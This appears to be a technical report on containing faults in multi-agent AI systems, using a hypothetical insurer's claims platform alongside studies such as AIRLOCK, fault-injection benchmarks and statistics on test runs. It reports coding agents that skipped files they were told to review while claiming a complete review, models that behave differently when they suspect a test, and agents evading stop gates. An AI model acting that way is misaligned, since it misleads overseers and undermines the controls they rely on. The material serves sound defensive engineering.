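The insurer should therefore hold the suspect payments before it knows which agent caused the error. It also has an advantage over the benchmarks because it can compare each amount with a document. About 30 claims are awaiting payment at any time. If every claim after the fault is wrong, the insurer can find the first wrong one in about five checks by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. It can compare that claim's document with the document reader's output, and then with the assessor's, to see where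 the amount changed.

### Testing the workflow with planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend testing whether the workflow works in daily use by planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. The insurer could copy an old claim, multiply the amount by ten and add it to the review queue at a random time, with payment blocked. The log would show whether the reviewer rejected it and how long that took.

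Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking agents' work. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Experienced people can miss most of the errors in work they review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Training helped only modestly. Checking a repair bill is simpler than reviewing a scientific paper, so claims staff may do much better, but the insurer would have to measure that.

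An AI reviewer needs the same test, and the result can depend on how much it can check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each result comes from only 25 drafts, but the first is a clear warning against a reviewer that reads the claim summary without opening the document. The triage record should therefore list the documents the reviewer opened, using the software's log rather than the reviewer's own account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. They usually claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

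Planting too many errors would distort the result. The reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when told that errors were common, and people might do the same. Two planted errors a day would add less than 2% to the insurer's 109 alerts and give 50 results in 25 days. The planted errors should also look like real ones, since a reviewer who notices that test claims always have old dates could pass as easily as the models that learned where the reasoning stopped. Some planted claims should be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error but also block a lot of correct work.

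Suppose the reviewers reject 45 of the 50 wrong claims, or 90% (95% confidence interval roughly 79% to 96%). If they reject only 35 of the 50 within the 17 minutes available, the rate that matters for payments is 70%. The detector finds only 90% of faults, so if its misses are unrelated to the reviewers', the two together would stop about 63% of faulty steps in time without the default hold. Planting errors in the queue tests only the reviewers, so the insurer has to test the detector and rehearse the rest of the response separately.

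The insurer should also compare results from quiet and busy hours. If reviewers catch nearly everything when five alerts are waiting but miss a third when twenty are waiting, the insurer has evidence for setting the workload limit between five and twenty alerts.

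## Stopping one agent while the others keep working

At 10:22 the insurer's shift manager has to decide what to stop. The document reader has misread 23 claims since 10:00, and the platform will start paying them at 10:30. Seven correct claims are due for payment between 10:23 and 10:29, and the renewals agent is finishing 40 renewals a minute. The table shows what each action would do if it took effect by 10:23.

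| Action (invented example) | Wrong payments that still go out | Healthy work |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the reader | 23, from 10:30 to 10:52 | Continues |
| Block the reader's output | 23, because the amounts have already left the reader | Continues |
| Stop the claims team, meaning every agent except renewals | None | Seven correct payments are late |
| Stop everything | None | Payments and renewals both stop |
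| Return to a checkpoint saved at 9:59 | None, if staff repair the reader first | The platform repeats 920 renewals and may repeat 23 payments |
| Pause the reader and hold the 23 claims | None | Continues |

The last action is clearly the best, but it is the only one that requires the platform to know which claims the fault has affected.

### Why stopping the source comes too late

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how far a fault can spread before anyone responds. In their smart-home service, a planner issued a device schedule with one corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered questions and switched a lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled other devices without using the schedule. In a typical run, the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks depended on the bad entry and the assistant had sent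 seven wrong lamp commands, with 13 more still to come.

Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command prevented all 13, but also blocked the automation agent's ten correct commands.

Emptying the queue of waiting actions would not have helped much either. Across seven other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when a late alarm sounded. The other 75 would come from work that had not started yet. Emptying the queue would help the insurer more, because its wrong payments wait there for half an hour.

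### Circuit breakers, separate pools and fallbacks

Service engineers have long dealt with a simpler case, where one program keeps calling another that has stopped working. The repeated calls tie up connections and memory that other work needs. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a component, the breaker, that sits between the two programs and counts failures. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. If failures within a set period exceed a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects every call immediately. After a time-out, it becomes half-open and allows a few trial calls. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if any fail.

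A breaker would respond to the reader's endless retries but not to its wrong amounts, because a call that misreads a claim still looks successful. The insurer could make the breaker count implausible amounts as failures and use old claims with known amounts as the trial calls. An administrator can also force a breaker open, so the shift manager could use it to stop calls to the reader.

A breaker that covers too much can cause an outage. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for several independent providers, since errors from one may block access to the others. If the insurer put one breaker on all calls to its language model, the reader's failures could cut all six agents off from the model.

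The platform also needs a fallback while the breaker is open. Microsoft's suggestions include returning a default or stored answer, and recording requests to replay later. An hour-old answer may be fine for a web page, but no default is safe for a repair bill. The insurer should queue new claims for staff to read and leave the amount out of any letter sent in the meantime.

Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* divides resources into separate pools so that each user can exhaust only its own. The insurer's token budgets do this for tokens. Connections, memory and worker processes need separate pools too. The drawback is that one pool may sit idle while another runs short.

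Airbnb adopted separate pools after growing without them. *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction* (Zhang and Sahin, 2026) describes a gateway in which about 600 modules shared a single running program, so one bad query could bring them all down. According to the talk's abstract, published by GraphQL, the team started with shuffle sharding, which gives each operation its own random combination of servers. With eight servers and two per operation, for example, there are 28 possible pairs, so if an operation crashes its pair, only about one in 28 of the others loses both servers. The team then added pools for quickly quarantining misbehaving operations. It is still working on modules that many operations use, because a fault in one can reach many pools at once. The insurer's reader is such a module, since every claim passes through it.

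### Stop commands that leave work running

A platform may report that an agent has stopped while some of its work continues. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks with very small programs. In all six, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the framework reported the run cancelled, often because the tool was running in a separate thread that the cancellation did not interrupt. The tests show that this can happen, but not how often. Khan's remedy was a gate outside the framework that every action must pass, and it blocked all the late actions in the tests. The insurer should likewise enforce a stop at the payment gateway, where the money leaves, as well as in the reader's own software.

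Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that shuts down signals its sub-agents to do the same. An orchestrator that crashes may never send that signal, so the sub-agents' permissions should also expire. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has each delegated permission expire no later than the permission it came from. *DelegateGuard* (2026) keeps a table of permissions outside the agents, and revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it.

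Permissions have to be short enough to expire before the deadline. Suppose the insurer's permissions last ten minutes and the platform stops renewing the reader's at 10:23. A forgotten sub-agent could keep changing claim records until 10:33, three minutes after the first wrong payment is due. A five-minute limit would stop it by 10:28.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why several signs of a successful stop may still be misleading. In its example, a task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes its login and detects that its process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still act on it. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action still went through when the task was only cancelled, but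 a block at the provider stopped it.

Revoking everything connected to the task can stop legitimate work, because the same worker may also be serving a second task with valid permission. Zhu and Wang's system lets the worker continue only if it switches to the second task's permission. The system reports whether the old permission can still cause actions, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. It never treats a time-out as success.

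### How AIRLOCK follows a fault

AIRLOCK, published in November 2026, is designed to hold back only the work a fault has reached. It runs on the EdgeCitadel platform, which puts a supervising program on each computer. Agents have no logins for outside devices, so their messages, shared data and outside actions all go through that program.

Permissions narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The child task receives only what both the administrator's policy and the parent's permissions allow:

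Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent)

If the parent task covers only one claim, the assessor can open only that claim, even if policy lets it open any. Each task also has a time limit and a quota. The supervising program refuses requests outside a task's scope, ends tasks that exceed their limits, and logs both events as possible alarms.

The supervising programs also log what each task reads and writes. A central controller combines these logs into a provenance graph, in which arrows run from the agent that produced each item of data to the agents that used it. Other arrows connect successive tasks that use the same conversation or shared memory, since something an agent read earlier may affect its later work. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, the controller counts everything the task received as used.

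When an alarm identifies a faulty output, the controller marks it as tainted and follows the arrows forward. A task v is tainted if it belongs to the set of origins, X₀, or if it used the output of some tainted task u after u became tainted:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or there is a u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here t_taint(u) is when u became tainted and t_use(u → v) is when v used u's output. The time condition clears the claims that the insurer's reader handled correctly before 10:00. But if the payment agent handled all claims in one conversation, the first wrong claim it opened would taint all its later payments, including correct ones, so the insurer should start a new conversation for each claim.

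This rule tracks exposure, so it also marks a task that read the bad data and ignored it. *PropGuard* (2026) instead judges whether each suspicious agent's state is harmful, looks for the source, and then repairs the affected interactions. That could spare more healthy work, but a wrong judgement could leave a harmful agent running.

### Quarantine and the minimum cut

AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine. It pauses each tainted task, blocks the task's outputs and holds everything the task has produced, including pending actions.

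Quarantine stops more than necessary when a tainted agent also does work that cannot cause protected actions. AIRLOCK's other mode looks for the cheapest set of switches that blocks every path from tainted work to a protected action. A switch can hold a task, a message or a single action, or withdraw a permission. If c(a) estimates the healthy work that switch a would disrupt, the controller chooses a set C to

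minimise Σ c(a) over all a in C, so that no path from tainted work to a protected action remains

Mathematicians call this a minimum cut. It is like finding the least disruptive set of roads to close so that nobody can drive from one town to another. The problem can be very hard to solve when one switch, such as cancelling a shared login, affects several agents. When each switch affects a single agent and the broader switches contain the narrower ones, a standard algorithm finds the exact answer in one pass.

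A switch also has to work in time. The controller counts it as blocking an action only if

current time + planning allowance + delay in applying the switch < earliest time of the action

The default allowance is 50 milliseconds and the default delay is 400 milliseconds. In a test with a four-second delay, a version that ignored these deadlines let a wrong action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none.

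Agents keep working during the calculation, so AIRLOCK starts cautiously. It applies a first cut, blocks outgoing actions from everything on the tainted side, and adds broader holds if time is short. It then waits for every computer involved to confirm the holds and for their logs up to that point to arrive before recalculating and releasing what it does not need to hold. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted protected action can occur after this moment. If a confirmation or log is missing, the controller keeps all the holds and marks the result as indeterminate.

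### A cut on the claims platform

Suppose the insurer now sends each letter at the same time as the payment. The letter writer drafts letters in one long conversation, so the wrong claims have tainted its context. The letter writer is also due to write 12 summaries for staff before the fault is repaired. The payment agent opens each claim only when payment is due, so it has not yet read a wrong one.

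| Switch (invented example) | What it blocks | Tasks it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the reader | New wrong amounts | None |
| Hold the 23 claims | Their payments | None |
| Withdraw the payment agent's access to the bank | All payments | 7 correct payments |
| Withdraw the letter writer's permission to send | All letters | 7 letters |
| Pause the letter writer | All letters and summaries | 7 letters and 12 summaries |
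| Pause the whole platform | Everything | All of these, and 40 renewals a minute |

The least disruptive way to block every path is to pause the reader, hold the 23 claims and withdraw the letter writer's permission to send, which delays seven letters. Withdrawing the bank access and the permission to send letters would also block every path, but would disrupt 14 tasks. Pausing the letter writer as part of a full quarantine would disrupt 19. The least disruptive option leaves the renewals agent running because no path from the reader's output goes through it, and the reader's token limit keeps enough capacity free for it.

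The holds take up to a minute and the first wrong payment is eight minutes away, so the holds are fast enough to count. If triage had lasted until 10:29:30, a hold that takes a minute would be too late to stop the first wrong payment, and the platform would need a faster switch. The insurer could also copy AIRLOCK's cautious start by holding all 30 waiting payments at 10:22 and releasing the seven correct ones once the gateway confirms the other 23 holds. The first correct payment might then leave a minute late.

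The 12 summaries remain a risk. They cannot trigger payments, but staff may act on any wrong amounts in them, so the platform should label them as suspect.

### Comparing the responses

Zhan and colleagues measured what each response kept running by calculating the fraction of at-risk healthy tasks that finished, giving more weight to tasks that needed more computing. Work that had to be redone did not count as kept. They called a run clean if no tainted protected action occurred after the alarm.

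The tests compared AIRLOCK with the controls built into A2A, a protocol agents use to assign each other tasks, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The main tests used seven workflows, each with seven agents spread across three sites. Scripted workers replaced the language models so that every system ran the same plans with the same faults. The alarm always identified the fault's true origin, and came either soon after the fault or once other agents had started using the bad data. In the runs with spreading faults, tainted tasks also took undeclared actions and started new tasks.

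| Response | Clean runs with wrong content | Clean runs with spreading faults | Healthy work kept, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | 68 percentage points below the minimum cut in paired runs |
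| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

After returning to a checkpoint, LangGraph eventually finished nearly all the healthy work, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. On the insurer's platform, a repeated action could be a second payment. AIRLOCK's results are much better, although 42 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of several percent.

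The difference between AIRLOCK's two modes is smaller than the medians of 83% and 100% suggest. In matched runs, the cut kept 2.9 percentage points more work on average, which could easily be chance. In ten runs where faults spread as aggressively as the test allowed, the cut had a clear advantage, keeping all the healthy work compared with 54% under quarantine.

Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing. In another comparison, with every response running on EdgeCitadel, a simpler version of AIRLOCK held tainted data and actions but did not pause agents or calculate a cut. It was clean in all 54 runs, kept a median of 94% of the healthy work, and needed only seven control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the cut. The team had predicted that the cut would contain spreading faults more often, but both versions contained all 12. Without tracing, stopping the faulty agent's team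 was clean in only 15 of the 54 runs, while blocking every protected action was clean in all 54 but kept 65% of the work. An insurer with six agents could reasonably start with the simpler version.

The insurer should report healthy work separately for each type of task. If it stopped the payment agent at 10:23, all seven correct payments due before 10:30 would be late. The renewals agent would finish 280 renewals in those seven minutes, so a combined count would still show 98% of the work completed.

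### Trials with language models

The team also tested AIRLOCK with real language models controlling real lamps. A group of agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar and posted announcements about the rooms. In the fault trials, the team corrupted one booking, either where the main planner read it or where one room's agent did. The 161 runs covered six arrangements of models, including Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In every faulted run, the model that read the false booking accepted it.

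Without containment, the agents using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 took 60 wrong protected actions after the alarm, and those using Gemma 4 or one of three commercial models took 75 across 20 runs. With either AIRLOCK mode, the agents took none, and the devices' own records showed that none of the lamp commands AIRLOCK held had taken effect. The lobby lamps, which didn't depend on the calendar, kept to their schedule. When the planner had read the false booking, full quarantine also stopped an assistant that answered questions about the day's schedule, so all six questions went unanswered. The cut left the assistant running, and it answered five of the six correctly.

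Keeping an agent running is less useful once bad data is in its memory. In the longer-running smart-home service with the late alarm, the assistant gave no correct answers under any of the responses tested. The cut protected the lamp but let the assistant give about 33 tainted answers per run. AIRLOCK does not repair an agent's memory, so the insurer would have to restore the letter writer to its state before 10:00 or start it afresh.

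EdgeCitadel can raise some alarms itself. In all 50 runs of the aggressive-spread tests, its detectors flagged tasks that exceeded their permissions, typically within 0.14 seconds. In a separate test that also included tasks exceeding their time limits, they caught 35 of 36 faults. Detectors like these would not catch the claim-reading agent's tenfold error, because that agent is permitted to read claims.

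### What AIRLOCK depends on

AIRLOCK can miss affected work if it starts tracing from the wrong place. In 36 runs, the team reported only a symptom, a bad result further along the chain. AIRLOCK ranked the true origin second every time, behind the symptom. Starting from the symptom was enough in 27 runs. In the other nine, a faulty plan had fed several branches, and AIRLOCK missed the branches beside the one with the symptom. If the insurer traced only from the assessor, it could likewise miss anything else that had used the reader's output. Tracing from every plausible origin would be safer, but it would also hold more healthy work.

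Every protected action also has to pass through the gateway. If the payment agent could log in to the bank's website through a browser, a hold on the gateway would not stop it. The design assumes that agents do not adapt to evade it, so the experiments provide little evidence about an agent that deliberately looks for such a route.

AIRLOCK can't undo harm from before the alarm, such as the first seven lamp commands. It also can't detect when somebody has fixed the problem. In a trial with three coding tools revising a document, three outdated passages led it to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared message board as tainted. The incidents stayed open even when an agent read the bad text to repair it. The insurer would need a person to approve each corrected claim before the platform released it.

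AIRLOCK also failed under heavier load. The team ran a workflow with 63 agents across 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two computers. Only one of the 22 runs was clean, and AIRLOCK could not confirm containment in any of them. It usually took its first decisions within about half a second, but the logs arrived so late that wrong actions went out before it detected them. At 63 sites the typical delay was 52 to 91 seconds. The controller never reported success and released no holds too early, but the agents still took 79 tainted actions. Failures already occurred at 16 sites, and the team puts the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three computers. Six agents are within that limit, but the insurer would need to test again as the platform grows.

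### The record of a stop

The insurer's record has to show that the stop worked and did not affect the other agents. The following entries would cover the 10:22 decision.

| Entry | Invented example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Claim read at 9:59 correct, claim read at 10:00 wrong | The hold began too late |
| Stop command | 10:22:05, shift manager pauses the reader, holds 23 named claims and withdraws permission to send letters | Nobody knows who ordered what |
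| Confirmation | 10:22:20, payment gateway confirms 23 holds; 10:22:35, last model call by the reader or its sub-agents | The software reported a stop while work continued |
| Blocked actions | 10:30 to 10:52, gateway blocks 23 payments | The hold existed only on paper |
| Healthy work | Seven correct payments on time, renewals steady at 40 a minute, seven letters late | The stop reached too far |

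The confirmation should come from the gateway, because the reader's framework may report a cancellation too early. The insurer should also record that the stop made the letters late. If the gateway confirms only 22 of the 23 holds, the insurer should record the result as "indeterminate" and keep all payments blocked until somebody finds the missing claim.

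## Fault-injection tests and how much they show

The record of a successful stop covers only one fault, and the insurer can't wait for the others to happen, but it can cause them. In fault injection, testers introduce a fault to observe how the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, traces the modern practice to the Simian Army, a set of Netflix tools that caused failures in the company's live service on purpose. The insurer should start with a copy of its platform and a test bank account.

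### Choosing the faults

Choosing which faults to inject should start with a hazard analysis, which means listing the harms to avoid and working back to their possible causes. The insurer's list would include a wrong payment, a false letter and stalled renewals. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend breaking the workflow into steps to see which agents depend on which, and looking for functions that only one agent can perform. At the insurer, other agents depend on the document reader, and none of them can replace it. For a hypothetical manufacturer, Reid and colleagues suggest giving the forecasting agent the same figure as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00" to find the formats it misreads. They would then inject one wrong figure and add up the resulting cost in materials, overtime and transport.

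Injecting faults at different places tests different defences. *MA-Mesh* (2026) halts agents without warning, corrupts the prompts they receive, and corrupts the messages between them. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the replies that tools send back. It tested five agent configurations against twelve faults, with ten trials of each combination. The agents passed 92% of the trials in which a tool failed outright, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. Tests limited to crashes and time-outs would therefore overstate how well agents handle faults.

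Fault-injection tests can easily leave out memory. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but not yet into memory. The insurer might have to write its own memory faults, such as a wrong amount in the letter writer's long conversation. Its tests should also slow down or cut off outside services, including the bank.

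Testers also have to decide how long a fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. In its 1,350 test combinations, most of which used permanent faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with six times as many parameters kept no larger share of its normal score. An intermittent fault may be harder for the insurer to contain. If the reader misreads only every fifth bill, staff can't find where the fault began by repeatedly halving the range of suspect claims, because one correct claim no longer means that all the earlier ones are correct.

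### Boundaries, controls and scores

The insurer should write down the expected boundary before each test, or it may be tempted to call any result a success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each injected fault with an expected response. For example, if an agent crashes, the orchestrator should catch the error and reassign the task. The insurer needs to add deadlines and specify which work may be late.

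Each test also needs a matched control, a run with the same claims and renewals but no fault. In their study of damaged messages, Zhou and colleagues sent the control runs through the same interception software as the fault runs but set it to change nothing, so the software could not explain any difference in results. They also checked that each fault had taken effect. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 318 never did, because the run ended before the targeted message. If the insurer counted such runs as passes, it would overstate the number of faults its platform had contained.

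Tests should score harm separately from the healthy agents' work, and both scores should come from records that the agents do not write. The table gives one test for each of the four kinds of fault.

| Fault (invented example) | What the test does at 10:00 | Boundary fixed beforehand | Evidence of harm | Evidence of healthy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | Ends the reader's process | No claim moves on without an amount from its document | Bank record of a payment for an unread claim | Bank record of the 30 claims already read, paid on time |
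| Agent overuses a shared allowance | Makes the reader retry endlessly | Reader uses at most 200,000 tokens a minute | Provider's record of a minute above the limit | Policy database shows 40 renewals a minute from a full queue |
| Agent produces wrong content | Multiplies each amount by ten as it leaves the reader | No wrong payments or letters; correct letters may be late, but correct payments and renewals may not | Payments or letters that do not match the documents | The 30 earlier claims paid on time, and 40 renewals a minute |
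| Agent exceeds its authority | Asks the payment agent, in the reader's name, to pay a claim at once | Gateway refuses, and the claim keeps its place in the queue | Bank record of a payment before its 30 minutes are up | Bank record of all other payments, made on time |

"On time" should allow a short delay, perhaps two minutes, because the platform may briefly hold all 30 claims while it identifies the suspect ones. A script can issue the shift manager's stop order at 10:22 in every run, since these tests measure the platform and staff need separate exercises. Once the platform passes each test, the insurer should combine the endless retries and the tenfold error in one test, as in the original incident.

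### Contracts and the search for counterexamples

Checking hundreds of runs by hand would be slow. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) proposes rules, called contracts, that software can check. Each contract is a yes-or-no condition on one step of a run or on the trace, the record of all the run's steps. One contract requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. Another requires the amount of unfinished work to fall at least once within a set number of steps, which would expose an endless loop.

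When a run breaks a contract, the software identifies the first step that broke it and saves what it needs to replay the run. As with failure attribution, that step may be only where an earlier agent's mistake became visible.

Paduraru and colleagues would also have a program search for faults that break a contract. The program looks for the cheapest disturbance that succeeds, within a fixed budget:

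cost = a × (tokens changed) + b × (faults switched on) + c × (size of the change)

The testers choose the weights a, b and c. On the claims platform, the search might begin with the tenfold error, which the check on amounts catches, and then try smaller ones. It might find that the platform pays $940 on an $840 bill without raising an alarm. This error costs less per claim than the tenfold one, but it could continue for months.

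The framework's containment rate is the share of injected faults that the platform contains. A fault counts as contained only if the platform detects it within a set number of steps and responds within a further set number, and the final output satisfies every relevant contract. The insurer would have to add time limits, because its payment deadline is in minutes and a step may take a second or a minute. The rate also doesn't measure whether unrelated work continues, so a platform that stopped the renewals agent after every fault could still score 100%.

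Paduraru and colleagues have only proposed this framework. They report no experiments on any part of it and plan to build a prototype next. Engineers have long used monitoring rules and fault injection in other software, but it remains to be shown that these contracts catch important failures on an agent platform, or that the search finds faults that testers would miss.

### What damaged messages do

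Zhou and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, did test working agents, in more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software engineering and office work. Three arrangements of agents attempted each task:

- In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
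- The flat arrangement adds a direct copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor gives the worker its task and checks the evidence that comes back.

The main experiment used three models and repeated each combination three times, with no fault and with each of six faults, for 18,900 runs. About 80% of the runs with a fault failed. For failures with complete detection records, the table shows how many were silent, meaning the run continued without an immediate sign of trouble.

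| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message replaces the current one | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker is lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence is lost or arrives too late | 0% |

Some of the tasks would have failed even without a fault, so matched controls are needed to isolate its effect. In the sequential and hierarchical arrangements, about 97% of the tasks that succeeded in the control run failed with an injected fault, compared with 37–62% in the flat arrangement, depending on the model.

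The flat arrangement did better because it had a second route. When the message carrying the worker's evidence was lost, the flat arrangement's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of either alternative. When the fault occurred earlier, the difference was less than one point, because both routes then lacked the same information. On a set of runs common to all the models and arrangements, switching to the flat arrangement turned 19–27% of failed runs into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%.

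So a second route carrying another copy of the reader's output would not help the insurer, which needs a fresh reading of the document. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejected faulty evidence and fetched it again. The success rate rose from 56% to 100% when parts of the evidence were missing, and from 50% to 100% when the evidence carried the wrong identity. In a further test where the fault reached every route, none of the 18 runs recovered.

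The effects also varied between tasks. In the flat arrangement, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs, while missing content caused 53% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs to fail. The insurer can't assume that either pattern applies to claims.

The failure rates are high partly because scoring was strict: a run with the right answer could fail if the required evidence was missing. The study also measured only whether the affected task succeeded, so it shows how faults spread but not whether unrelated agents would have kept working.

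### Whether later agents correct the error

The assessor agent might notice the reader agent's mistake without any special safeguards. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied this kind of correction in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer while working on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations and answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and exam subjects.

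Depending on the model and role, the later agents repaired errors at rates of 1.3% to 10.0% and spoiled correct answers at rates of 0.25% to 1.9%. Barrak does not state whether the repair rates are shares of the wrong answers or of all answers. Other results in the paper imply much more correction in some chains than these low rates suggest, or than Reid and colleagues' summary that later agents corrected only a small fraction of errors. On the exam questions, GPT-4o as planner was wrong in 213 of 526 runs, but only about 84 of the final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the errors, or about 60%. The same calculation gives at least 16% for the logic questions. When Gemini, the strongest of the three models on the exam questions, was the planner, 58 plans and about 57 final answers were wrong, so the later agents made almost no net difference.

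How much the later agents correct thus seems to depend on how much they can add. Barrak's executors and critics had the original question and could solve it themselves. The insurer's assessor may see only an amount, so the insurer could run the wrong-content test both with and without giving the assessor the original document. Newer models may correct more than these did, but they still cannot recover an amount they have no way of seeing.

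### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that every run in a campaign succeeds. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because n independent runs would all succeed by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AIRLOCK's simpler version stayed clean in 54 runs, which gives a bound of 5.4%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. The figure of about 3,800 for the marker tests came from a more conservative type of interval. If each run takes an hour and the insurer has one test copy of the platform, 299 runs take about 12 days and 2,995 take about four months.

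After one failure, the insurer would need more runs, 473 in total, to show a failure rate below 1%. It should set the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will tend to underestimate the failure rate. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count should start again.

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here. For a success rate s over n runs, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when every run succeeds, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this type of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred results.

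The bound is a rate per fault, not per day or per payment. If the reader goes wrong four times a year and at most 5.4% of those faults escape containment, the insurer should expect no more than about one uncontained fault every five years. This estimate holds only if the real faults resemble the injected ones.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about others. If the platform contains a tenfold error on a clearly printed bill 300 times, the insurer still knows little about how it would handle a handwritten one. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each. If every repetition gives the same result, the insurer has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. With 300 scenarios chosen independently from those the insurer expects to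 face, the bound would be 1%.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with several questions on each passage. Once the calculation allowed for the grouping, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula suggested. Miller also shows what repetition can achieve. With n scenarios and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

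(V + R/K) / n

V is the variation between scenarios, and R is the random variation between runs of the same scenario. Repeating runs reduces only the contribution from R. In Miller's example, where R is twice V, running everything twice cuts the variance by a third, and more repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. Doubling the number of scenarios always halves the variance.

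The unit of analysis should therefore be the scenario. Zhou and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, and the software library *evalci* (2026) does the same for other grouped results. Paduraru and colleagues propose ordinary confidence intervals based on the total number of runs, including repeated runs of the same task, which could make a result look more certain than it is.

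Pairing each faulty run with its control helps because some work is slow or difficult in both. The variance of the difference between two runs, A and B, is:

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how closely the two sets of results rise and fall together. Suppose the times in the insurer's paired test of 200 renewals have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the correlation between the healthy and faulty runs is 0.9. If the insurer treats the two runs as if they used different renewals, the margin of error for the difference in average time is about 5.9 seconds, so it would miss a three-second slowdown. If it compares the runs renewal by renewal, the margin falls to about 1.9 seconds, which is small enough to detect the slowdown. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this benefit depends on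 a positive correlation.

### Unforeseen faults and suspicious models

Calculations of this kind don't cover faults that nobody thought to inject. A test plan would have been very unlikely to include the AI Village agents' search for an invented contact list, for example. Reid and colleagues (2026) add that agents adapt to one another and that the links between them change after deployment, so real use differs widely from test conditions.

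A model may also behave differently if it detects possible signs of a test, such as round amounts, a customer called Test or a bank account that never runs out of money. If the payment agent refuses an improper request only because of those signs, passing the test is weak evidence of what it would do with real money.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of budgets, permissions and holds less than tests of its judgement, because a gateway blocks a held payment whatever the payment agent suspects. Reid and colleagues (2025) include a malfunctioning or adversarial agent among their suggested tests, and the insurer can create one by replacing the reader agent with a script that behaves as badly as the testers can devise. A script cannot suspect anything, so if the platform contains it, that isn't because the reader behaved well, although the other five agents might still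 notice the test.

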